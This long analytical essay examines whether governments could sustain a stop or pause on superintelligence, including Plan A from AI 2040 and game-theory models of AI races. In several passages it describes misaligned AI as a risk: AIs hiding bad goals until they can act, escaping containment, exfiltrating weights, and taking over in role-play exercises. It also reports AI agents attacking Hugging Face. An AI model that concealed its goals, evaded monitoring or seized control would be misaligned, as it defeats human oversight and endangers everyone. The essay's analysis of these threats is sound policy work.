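Bourgon replies that leaders can change their minds. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Bourgon says the film depressed Reagan for two weeks and did much to persuade him to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. Finke notes that John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. He argues that beliefs like this made governments accept inspections they would otherwise have found intolerable. Bourgon can imagine Donald Trump, who likes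 making deals, reaching one with Xi Jinping if Trump came to believe in the danger of superintelligence.

These examples show that fear can start negotiations. Maintaining a stop for decades is harder, because every new leader has to be persuaded. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. Finke expects governments to revise their views of AI faster than their views on most other subjects.

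A successful stop might also weaken the fear that sustained it. Years would pass without a disaster, and safety research would advance, as the agreement intends. Eventually a government might decide that its own scientists had solved the control problem, while others still disagreed. That government would again see superintelligence as worth having, and would have a reason to start building it before its rivals reached the same conclusion.

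MIRI's best reply is that a treaty and a taboo can outlast the mood that produced them. Both members of the council would have to agree before anyone could loosen the draft treaty's limits, and a country that left would lose its AI infrastructure. Bourgon compares the taboo he hopes for with the one against altering the genes of human embryos. He says tens of thousands of people could do this, but few try, and scientists shun those who do. The comparison is encouraging about individual researchers, but it is weaker evidence about governments, which can work in secret and protect their scientists from disgrace.

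The threat of a united coalition would also restrain a small state more than it would the United States or China. Under the draft, even a surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's consent, so either power could block one on its own territory. The other could still use its spies and, under the draft, act in self-defence without permission, but it would be confronting a nuclear power. Both governments would therefore have to keep believing that a stop was needed.

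### A selfish case that needs less fear

A government might have reason to stop even if it thought extinction unlikely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues this using a game-theory model of two self-interested states. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that building superintelligence first would not protect a state, because a superintelligence that escapes control, unlike the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, endangers its maker too.

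In the game, each state either races or pauses. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control. Suppose the winner takes everything. A safe victory then counts as 1, a safe defeat as 0, and loss of control as −*D* for both sides. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas imply that neither gains by breaking a mutual pause if

*D* ≥ (1 − e^(−*r*/σ)) / (2*r*) − 1

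Here *r* is the risk of losing control, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. *D* is how much worse a government thinks losing control would be than a safe defeat, divided by how much better it thinks victory would be than defeat. With *r* at 0.15 and σ at 0.1, one of the values the paper uses, a government with a *D* of at least 1.6 does best to keep the pause if its rival does too. If *D* is above about 8.9, it does best to pause even while its rival races. Between these values the game is a stag hunt, and below 1.6 both states race.

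A threshold of 1.6 is low for a government that takes extinction seriously. Even if the risk were only 5%, the threshold would be about 2.9 by the same formula. It is lower when the winner gains less or the outcome is harder to predict, but rises towards 4.2 as a state falls further behind, because racing gives that state a chance it would not otherwise have. China may therefore need more persuading than the United States.

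The main weakness is that the pause in the model only slows the contest, and one of the two states still ends up with a safe superintelligence. Under a lasting stop, neither would. If each state valued a lasting stop at half of what it expects from the model's pause, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 3.6. A state that was happy with ordinary AI might value the stop more highly and so be easier to satisfy.

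Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their KU Leuven essay. In their model, the two states choose only once and agree on how bad a loss of control would be. The model also leaves out elections, although the American four-year cycle may reward decisions that hurt the country later. The researchers point to open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people increasingly see AI as dangerous, but they accept that current investment and rhetoric suggest the great powers expect to benefit from racing.

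Racing to superintelligence carries risks besides losing control of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that the United States could reach superintelligence without China first going to war to prevent it. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a case in which restraint leaves both countries better off, yet each still has an incentive to advance in secret. In that model, the agreement holds only while each country would have enough time to respond if the other cheated.

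## The case that a stop could hold only for a time

MIRI would keep its agreement in force until somebody can show that superintelligence is safe, however long that takes. Others think governments could agree not to build superintelligence and check on each other, but expect any such agreement to break down within a few decades. They would use the time to learn how to control superintelligence, and would build it before the agreement failed.

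The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed plan of this kind, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The project's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is also a year-by-year story, but it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but it arrives in 2040 under the recommended course, Plan A. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted the change spread over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

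### The deal of 2029

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner has five options, which Kokotajlo described in an August interview with Lawfare. Plan D, the default, is to race. Plan C is to slow down by a few months for safety while staying ahead of China, and Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage. The other two plans require a deal with China, either to shut AI development down (Plan S) or to let it continue slowly under inspection (Plan A).

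Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why China might accept. Its leaders have similar fears about losing control, and they are behind, so an enforced tie would suit them. The two countries would be tied in what their AI models can do, but the United States would keep its lead in chips throughout.

Neither government would have to trust the other. Together they would trace the existing chips, move nearly all of them to data centres that both could audit, and send new chips only to licensed customers. Some data centres would serve the public, and conversations with a chatbot would stay as private as they are now. Slow connections between the chips would make these sites very inefficient for training. Companies would train new models at separate sites and publish everything about how they trained them, but not the finished weights.

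Kokotajlo calls this total research transparency. Outside scientists could spot dangerous methods, and rival governments could see whether companies were following the rules. Companies in other countries could also catch up, so no single firm or state would control all the most capable AI. MIRI's draft would do nearly the opposite by restricting research on better training methods. Plan A also aims to slow such research, and it predicts that companies will invest less in discoveries they have to give away. A co-author has since conceded, however, that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

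Each country would supervise its own companies, with no global regulator, and the others could complain, bargain or threaten if they disliked what they saw. Smaller countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. As a safeguard, each superpower would be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed.

| Date | Events under Plan A |
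|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal and halt AI development for about six months while they set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models under a ceiling on ability, which both governments raise together |
| About 2035 | AI matches top human professionals in nearly every field, and governments then pause again |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid work, and the rest live on a public dividend |
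| 2040 | Governments conclude that they can trust AI, and the push to superintelligence resumes |

### What the second pause is for

The authors chose the level of top human experts because they think people could still control such systems. Alexander expects them to resemble today's AI closely enough for current safety methods to more or less work. If the methods failed, the AIs would still be shut inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

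The world would then use these systems to research alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that people would endorse. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo said that a decade of purely human research would probably not be enough. He said that a billion AI researchers, each as good as a human and thinking 100 times faster, might plausibly finish in a few years if they were honest.

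He thinks a pause of a few months would be far too short. An AI with bad goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so its makers could not simply test it and fix what went wrong. They might also have to abandon a training run and start again with a different design, perhaps several times before reaching superintelligence.

If the research succeeded, governments would first give trusted AIs the final say over a few things, such as whether anyone could launch nuclear weapons, while people continued to make ordinary policy. In the story, the intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander says it comes this soon only for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AIs wanted to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

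Plan A could therefore turn into a lasting stop, though under harder conditions than MIRI's. By the late 2030s the world would have many more chips than today, and AI that could do most of the work of building superintelligence. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal then failed, those chips and that AI would make the race much faster than if nobody had paused.

Some readers doubt that people would still be in charge by then. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter could not take seriously a world where millions of human-level AIs work for ten years and humans still get to decide whether to hand over power. The reply was that governments should pause at a lower level if the controls turned out to be too weak. That is sensible, but governments would have to notice the weakness in time. Kokotajlo himself thinks Plan A would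 most likely fail because regulators approved a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the early years. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan covers at length how governments would see what everyone's chips were doing, but barely covers how they would decide what to allow.

Another commenter wanted to stop at once, with exceptions for narrow uses such as drug development, and let the general abilities of 2026 spread through the economy over the next 50 to 100 years. He argued that most people do not want to live in the transformed world Plan A would create, even if it made them rich. Under Plan A, economic output is expected to grow so fast that governments would limit it to one doubling a year. But Kokotajlo believes that AI frozen at today's level would change the world about as much as the internet did, over some 20 years, so stopping earlier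 would still leave plenty for ordinary AI to do.

### Why Plan A's authors rank a shutdown lower

Kokotajlo takes Plan S seriously and thinks it might be even better than Plan A at preventing a concentration of power. His main objection is that the agreement probably would not last. Once it broke down, AI progress would resume at full speed, and the world might have learned little in the meantime about how to control AI.

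Alexander gives several reasons to expect a breakdown. Arms control agreements decay. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades before Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. By the project's calculations, a country that had hidden a small share of its chips might use them to reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Training would also get cheaper, and the longer the world waited, the more likely it would be to suffer some other disaster that AI might have prevented.

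Politics rather than a secret breakout ended both agreements, though two is a small sample. An AI agreement could fail the same way. Kokotajlo gives the example of a war over Taiwan, unrelated to AI, that leads both sides to close their data centres to inspectors. Each would then suspect the other of racing.

The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 role-playing exercises, in which people act as governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the United States and China already willing to try something like Plan A, and these went better on average. But in about two of those ten, the players restricted chips without opening up the research. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment made little progress over several years. Then a new American administration removed the limits, and AIs with the wrong goals took over. These exercises show only what their players find believable,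 but these two illustrate why Kokotajlo wants research to continue during a slowdown.

He has two further reasons for preferring Plan A. If a secret project existed, the open projects could adjust their speed to stay ahead of it, whereas under a complete shutdown it would eventually overtake everyone. Under Plan A, people would also get most of the economic benefits of AI without waiting for superintelligence.

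The argument from decay also applies to Plan A. A deal made in 2029 would have to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036 to reach its planned end. Governments would also have to agree on every rise in the ceiling, which would require more of them than keeping a shutdown in place. But Plan A would benefit its members while it was in force, and it would need to last only about a decade rather than a century. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades.

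### Making a shutdown harder to undo

Governments could keep racing from resuming as soon as a shutdown ended by making the industry slow to rebuild. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that the United States, its allies and China destroy a large part of their AI chips, along with the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. They would also disperse the engineers so that their know-how was lost. Even if the agreement collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the deal.

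One of the scenario's authors answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, such a project would be tiny compared with the legal data centres, but in a world without them it could be decisive. Its researchers might spend the 2030s improving their methods while negotiations over how to restart AI safely dragged on, and by 2040 they could be a few years from automating AI research.

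The commenter was less afraid of this, and thought governments that had just destroyed their own chip industries would probably be too frightened of AI to run such a project. Hidden chips would also wear out, perhaps after five years of use, and the project would have nowhere to buy replacements. And unless its AI could conquer the world from a hidden site, it would have to build robots and factories that other countries would see.

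Dismantling the supply chain would be expensive and would also reduce ordinary AI, since existing services could not replace chips that failed. It would probably crash the stock market too. The commenter guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a crash 30% to 50% as large, because investors could not know whether its first pause would ever end.

A less drastic variant would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. Another participant in the discussion thought this could buy 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Governments know how to track physical objects like chips and factories, but it is hard to tell a harmless improvement in training from a dangerous one. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the industry illustrated this difficulty with a hypothetical. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its chatbot smoother to use, academics notice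 that the model also seems smarter, and by the time regulators have worked out why, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. He doubted that regulating research could slow progress by more than half.

Restricting chips would also slow the research. Kokotajlo guessed in the Lawfare interview that progress would be about a third as fast with a tenth of the compute. If the deal failed, the racers would have to build new data centres before they could go at full speed.

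He told 80,000 Hours that he would be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms. He still leans towards his own version, mainly because governments can destroy a data centre but cannot make people forget a discovery. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to escape control than larger numbers of the existing kind. Spare compute might also help with safety. Many of today's models write out their reasoning in readable words, and future designs might drop this because it is inefficient. With ten times as many chips, a company could keep the readable design even if it needed ten times the compute.

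Both variants prolong a shutdown without settling what people should do with the extra years. One answer is to raise human intelligence. A participant in the same discussion argued that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If so, it makes sense to delay superintelligence until cleverer and wiser people can decide about it. He suggested raising the whole IQ distribution by three standard deviations, or 45 points.

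The scenario's author replied that this would take at least 40 years even if everything went extremely fast, and probably more than 60, because most people would have to get used to the idea. He was also unsure it would help, since many of the people racing to build superintelligence today are highly intelligent. A smaller programme could begin sooner. One cognitive enhancement researcher thought genetic engineering of embryos was quite likely to work within a couple of decades. The children would then need about 20 years to grow up, so the first enhanced scientists would start work around the 2060s. An agreement would have to last at least until then for this answer to matter.

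### How long, and how likely

Alexander put numbers on the middle view in June 2026, writing in Astral Codex Ten that a well-designed pause could gain 20 to 50 years, though not all of them would be needed if safety research went well. He meant a pause close to Plan A. The United States and China would monitor each other's data centres and limit training to a slow, agreed rate, so that researchers could test each generation of AI thoroughly before companies built the next.

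Alexander has doubts about a complete stop because cheaper training would eventually let small groups into the race. A project that needs a data centre the size of a city today might later need only a university's computers, and two governments cannot watch every laboratory in the world. He says in *Introducing Plan A* that stopping the fall in training costs altogether could require either a general slowdown in economic progress or measures that look authoritarian.

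At the slower of the two rates of efficiency improvement that Barnett cites, a 10,000-chip training run would fit on 16 chips in about six years. To stretch that to 20 years, governments would have to hold improvement to about 38% a year, and to stretch it to 50 years, about 14%. Superintelligence may need much more compute than today's models, which would allow more time, but better chips would offset some of that. Alexander's range is therefore plausible only if the agreement slows research considerably as well as limiting training.

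In June he gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree on a well-designed pause while humans could still stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. An AI disaster might frighten both governments into agreeing, or a new American administration might be keener to negotiate. But he expected technology companies to lobby hard against a pause, and he feared that a treaty with "pause" in its title would be a poor compromise.

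His estimate was only 15% if the United States decided to seek a pause immediately and opened talks with China. China had reason to agree, since it was behind and would gain from almost any delay. But specialists in Washington had told him that Chinese negotiators hardly ever agree to anything, and he expected the Trump administration to mishandle the talks. Leaders on either side might also refuse to believe the inspections would work. He set this estimate below the 40%, even though he was assuming American willingness, because an immediate attempt would leave no time for a disaster or an election to change anyone's mind.

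Alexander thinks a pause would mainly delay the danger and leave most of it in place, and the prospect of one hardly changes his estimate of a 20% chance of doom. But he thinks time is valuable if people use it well. In his view, a very good alignment team with years to work and plenty of compute would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team in a hurry.

Kokotajlo is more pessimistic about what will happen, though events since the launch have encouraged him a little. According to Lawfare, he raised his estimate that the United States will follow Plan A from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and cut his estimate for Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30% to 20%. 80,000 Hours reports that the whole team's estimates for Plan A range from 5% to 20%, while the Japanese site Timewell gives a range of 3% to 15%. Alexander's 40% is higher partly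 because it covers any well-designed pause, not just Plan A.

Kokotajlo thinks there would still be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted Plan A. He now regrets that the scenario has the United States wait for China before doing anything serious. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted the drawbacks of regulation. Chinese companies also build heavily on American advances, so he expects that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

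## Whether restraint or racing pays better

A government has a reason to break a stop only if it expects to do better by racing. Several researchers have modelled that choice as a game between two countries. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how dangerous superintelligence is and how much the winner gains.

### Four payoffs

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan gives a number to each of the four outcomes. *Y* is the value a country places on surviving, apart from any power it holds. *Z* is the extra value of having strategic control over the world, and χ is the share of that control a country keeps when neither side wins outright. A country loses *c* by advancing towards superintelligence and *d* by pausing. The chance of catastrophe is *p*₀ if neither country advances, *p*₁ if one does and *p*₂ if both do. A catastrophe wipes out *Y*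 and *Z* for everyone.

In the baseline example, *Y* is 1, *Z* is 4, χ is 0.5, *c* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.2. The three chances of catastrophe are 10%, 20% and 40%.

| What happens | Payoff to the country | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | (1 − *p*₀)(*Y* + χ*Z*) − *d* | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It breaks out while its rival holds back | (1 − *p*₁)(*Y* + *Z*) − *c* | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | (1 − *p*₂)(*Y* + χ*Z*) − *c* | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
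| It waits while its rival advances | (1 − *p*₁)*Y* − *d* | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

The choice between restraint and racing is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, advancing yields a payoff of 3.2 and restraint 2.5. If the rival advances, joining the race yields 1.0 and waiting 0.6. So both race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both held back. Of the 1.5 each side loses, 0.9 comes from the greater danger and 0.6 from the cost of development.

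Gan assumes this ranking to work out how much monitoring the two countries would pay for, and says that no evidence guides the choice of *Y* and *Z*. The example therefore shows what a prisoner's dilemma over AI would look like, but it isn't evidence that real governments are in one.

### What happens as the danger rises

The following calculation, which is not Gan's, uses the same formulas to show how the game changes with the danger. If the chance of catastrophe, *p*, is the same whether one country advances or both do, and everything else is unchanged, the payoff for mutual restraint is still 2.5. The payoff is 4.2 − 5*p* for breaking out, 2.2 − 3*p* for racing together, and 0.8 − *p* for waiting while the rival advances.

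Breaking out is no longer worthwhile when *p* is above 0.34, because 4.2 − 5*p* is then less than 2.5. Joining a race the rival has started is no longer worthwhile when *p* is above 0.7, because 2.2 − 3*p* is then less than 0.8 − *p*.

| Chance of catastrophe | Game | Example | Both hold back | Break out | Both race | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | Prisoner's dilemma | *p* = 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
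| 0.34 to 0.7 | Stag hunt | *p* = 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Above 0.7 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does | *p* = 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

In the middle range, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Take *p* = 0.5 and let *q* be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing then yields 2.5*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) on average, and advancing yields 1.7*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*). Pausing is at least as good when 0.8*q* ≥ 0.4(1 − *q*), or *q* ≥ 1/3. So a government that thought catastrophe as likely as not should pause even if it believed its rival would probably race, provided it saw at least a one-in-three chance that the rival would pause. That threshold rises to two in three at *p* = 0.4 and falls to about 13% at *p* = 0.6.

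These ranges depend on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares this assumption with its opposite, using a simpler game in which each player decides whether to let AI start improving itself. If each attempt brings its own separate danger, the game is never a stag hunt. It goes straight from a prisoner's dilemma to a game where starting is a mistake whatever the other player does. A stag hunt appears only if either all attempts end in disaster or none do. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably in between.

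The effect is just as strong with Gan's payoffs. If the two countries' dangers were fully independent, the game would be a stag hunt only for dangers between about 0.34 and 0.36, and above that range restraint would always be best. This favors a stop between governments that see a serious danger, because a country that thinks its rival is already risking everyone's lives has less reason to do the same if its own attempt would add to the risk.

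### The size of the prize

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses a model with fewer parts. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control, and losing control is equally bad for both. The game then turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt when the chance of losing control reaches

gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

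If a government thinks catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, restraint becomes the better choice once the risk of catastrophe from racing passes 10%. Hunter Ash says the risk must be well above 50%, but that is true only for a government that thinks the gain from victory would be larger than the loss from catastrophe. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because the government is deciding whether to start racing while its rival is holding back.

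The 0.34 above comes from the same formula. In Gan's example, a safe victory is worth 1.7 more than mutual restraint and a catastrophe is worth 3.3 less, and 1.7 / (1.7 + 3.3) = 0.34. Gan's imaginary governments therefore think catastrophe is only about twice as bad as victory is good. Most people would probably put the ratio much higher. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, which would be enough for a stag hunt if catastrophe were nine times as bad as victory is good.

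One commenter replied that the gain from winning might be enormous, because a leader who expects to die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live more or less forever. The author doubted that people in government think this way, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected politicians to start considering longer life at about the same time as they start considering the risk of extinction, since they would do both once they took superintelligence seriously.

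Neither model accounts for the part of the prize that is lost if nobody ever builds superintelligence. In Gan's example, two countries that hold back still get half of *Z* each, as if they had divided the whole prize. Suppose each country valued its position in a world of ordinary AI at half as much, so that mutual restraint paid 1.6 instead of 2.5. Below a 20% chance of catastrophe, both would then prefer an open race to a stop, which the post calls Deadlock. From 20% to 52% they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and the stag hunt would shrink to the range from 52% to 70%. A government that is content with ordinary AI is therefore much easier to keep in a stop than one that considers it second best.

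Much of the disagreement described so far is about the size of these quantities. MIRI expects everyone to die, which puts *p* near 1, and a government that agreed would hold back whatever its rivals did. Aschenbrenner and Ash put more weight on the prize, and governments that shared their view would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Alexander's 20% chance of doom would also produce a prisoner's dilemma with Gan's weights, though it is not an estimate for an unrestrained race. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, which Gan uses elsewhere in the paper, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, restraint would be the best choice even if a rival raced.

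### Three dangers of winning

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that governments are well informed and care most about survival. It argues that if both assumptions are true, racing is a mistake because it brings three dangers.

The first is a war between great powers. A superintelligence that could disable a nuclear arsenal would threaten every nuclear state without a superintelligence of its own, so a rival might attack the project's data centres and chip factories before it finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack, and doubt them all. The rival might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too large to hide.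 Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win the race, but that would require the race to be very close, leaving no time for safety.

They take no view on how likely loss of control is in general, but argue that a decisive advantage makes it both worse and more likely. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers if it escaped their control. And to get that far ahead before others caught up, a country would have to improve its AI extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

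The last danger is that power would become concentrated at home. The company, official or agency in charge of the superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over the country's own citizens as over foreign armies, and could carry out a coup. An American victory in the race might therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They therefore think an agreement could last even if inspections were far from perfect.

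The argument is strong against anyone who accepts its premises, but the three dangers do not all deter the same people. The threat of war does little to deter planners who expect to keep their breakout secret until it is over. A coup would be a disaster for a country, but the person leading it may see it as a benefit of winning. Only loss of control threatens every possible winner, so the case for a stag hunt still depends mostly on how likely governments think loss of control is.

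### How a stag hunt ends in a race

In a stag hunt, a stop is possible but not necessarily likely, because racing is also an equilibrium. With *p* at 0.5, a country whose rival is certain to race gets 0.7 by racing and 0.3 by waiting. It faces the danger either way, but racing gives it a share of control.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same pattern in a model for the research organisation RAND. They compare careful with accelerated development of AGI, which one of two countries is sure to build, so their careful option is slower than racing but is not a stop. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

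(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

*A* is the payoff for coming first and *B* the payoff for coming second. *x* is the chance that a careful country comes first against one that accelerates, and *c* is the harm both suffer if either accelerates. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter. Accelerating against a careful rival gains a country 2 before subtracting *c*, so if *c* is greater than 2, neither country benefits from accelerating while the other is careful. But once the rival has accelerated, both suffer *c* regardless, and accelerating still gains 2. A larger *c* can therefore make mutual restraint an equilibrium, but mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large *c* is.

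Abraham and colleagues also model the countries choosing repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier if careful development earns more from ordinary AI in the meantime, and if both countries expect AGI to take a long time. If they believe AGI is close, those earnings matter less, so the current speed of progress may make cooperation harder.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the most pessimistic version. In his game-theory model, the race is already under way and each side assumes the other is accelerating. Global ruin would hurt a side equally whether it waited or deployed its AI first, so the prospect of ruin doesn't affect which choice looks better. Rational governments may then deploy an AI even if they expect the result to be bad for them, and they do so in more cases when the potential disaster is greater. Tan thinks even a serious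 accident would not stop them, because the winner would still take everything. This contradicts the hope that a disaster would frighten governments into a treaty. He proposes making developers liable for harm and having the winner share the prize, so that coming second is less ruinous.

With Gan's payoffs, the danger only partly cancels out. If a rival is racing, a country gains (1 − *p*)χ*Z* − (*c* − *d*) by racing rather than waiting. The value of survival, *Y*, drops out, as Tan predicts. But a country must survive to benefit from a share of control, so the advantage of racing shrinks as the danger grows and vanishes at *p* = 0.7. Tan's result also requires that a second racer add little danger. His argument is therefore a good reason to agree on a stop before a race reaches its last stage, but it does not show that a stop would fail once in place.

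Conitzer asks why anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium, where everyone races, when the obvious choice is to do nothing. He imagines two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle lit by either of them would burn the whole house down. Someone living there alone would never light one. But if one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other can't protect the house by giving them up. Conitzer suggests that the neighbours formed the habit when candles were small and harmless, and kept it up when shops began to sell only large ones. AI companies and governments may likewise expect each other to race because they have always raced.

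*AI as a Trojan horse race* also argues that the fact that many people are building AI as fast as they can does not show that speed is in their interest. If everyone assumes that their rivals have good reason to race and cannot be persuaded to stop, nobody tries to coordinate. A 2023 essay in Time had already pointed out that one of the parties can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win this one.

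### Holding back alone or together

Carlsmith illustrates the choice between racing and restraint with an example in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If your rival is rushing, rushing too is the better choice, since it is safer and gives you a better world if humanity survives. If your rival is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction, which probably outweighs the benefit of a better position. The expectation that a rival will race can therefore be self-fulfilling, because a country that announces that its rival is bound to cheat, and races for that reason, gives the rival a reason to race.

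He distinguishes restraint by one party from restraint by several. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead" without anyone's permission by spending its extra time on safety. But it gains only as much time as it was ahead, and racing to build up a lead uses up everyone else's. Any developer can also drop out of the race, though those who stay in are as dangerous as before. It might do so to take some pressure off the others, or because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will.

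In Gan's example, dropping out while a rival races is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.7, while mutual restraint has a payoff of 2.5 at any level of danger. This is why Carlsmith thinks collective restraint is needed, though it is harder to arrange. He is more hopeful that a government could restrain its own companies, since solving such problems is part of a government's job, but he is fairly pessimistic even about that. No such authority exists over countries, and he doubts the world should create one.

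Carlsmith also considers the harm restraint could do even if everyone takes part. If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and prevent other disasters, each year of waiting would allow deaths and disasters it could have prevented. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes at roughly 0.1%. To be worthwhile, another year of waiting would then have to lower the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks a reduction that large would be easy to achieve for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

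By this measure, a stop that produced no progress on safety would soon cease to be worthwhile, even without a rival. That conclusion holds only for people who eventually want superintelligence. People who would be happy never to build it see little harm in the delay, particularly if ordinary AI can supply many of the same cures.

### When governments disagree about the danger

The calculations so far give both countries the same *p*, but each government's choice depends on its own beliefs. Carlsmith warns that a government that does not believe in the danger may race regardless of what others do, and may not even want an agreement. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides see the risks alike, and list this among the limitations of their model.

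Using Gan's payoffs again, suppose one country puts *p* at 0.5 and the other at 0.2. The first would pause if the second did. But the second is in a prisoner's dilemma and would race even if the first paused, and the first, knowing this, would race too. Both would prefer a joint pause, which each values at 2.5, to a race between them, but neither can rely on the other's self-interest to maintain the pause.

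A mistake about the other side's beliefs can do the same damage. Suppose both countries put *p* at 0.5, but each thinks it more than two-thirds likely that the other is a sceptic who will race. Each then races, although they agree about the danger. To avoid this, each has to know that the other shares its view. Summits, shared research and public statements by leaders can help with that, so they have some value even before there is a treaty to sign.

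Outsiders can't easily tell what China's leaders believe. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, only Washington has so far appeared to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. But Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A nervous American official could easily mistake that company's plan for state policy.

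Even when countries agree about the danger, they can want different things because one of them is behind. In what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", the leader pauses because it expects to come first without rushing, while the laggard tries to overtake it. For a leader with an 88% chance of winning an even contest, their formulas imply that subversion happens when both sides think losing control would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

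A sceptical government might still keep a stop if it expected a breach to start a race. With *p* at 0.2, staying in yields 2.5, while breaking out yields 3.2 if nobody responds and 1.6 if the rival starts racing too. The government therefore does better by staying in if it thinks the chance of such a response is above about 44%.

But the rival has to be willing to respond. A country that puts *p* at 0.8 gets −0.2 by joining the race and 0.0 by waiting, so its threat to restart is not credible. Gan gets the same result with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. The governments that most want a stop may therefore be the least able to defend it by threatening to race. They would need a different threat, such as cutting off the cheat's chip supply or attacking its data centres.

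## How quickly a secret breakout could succeed

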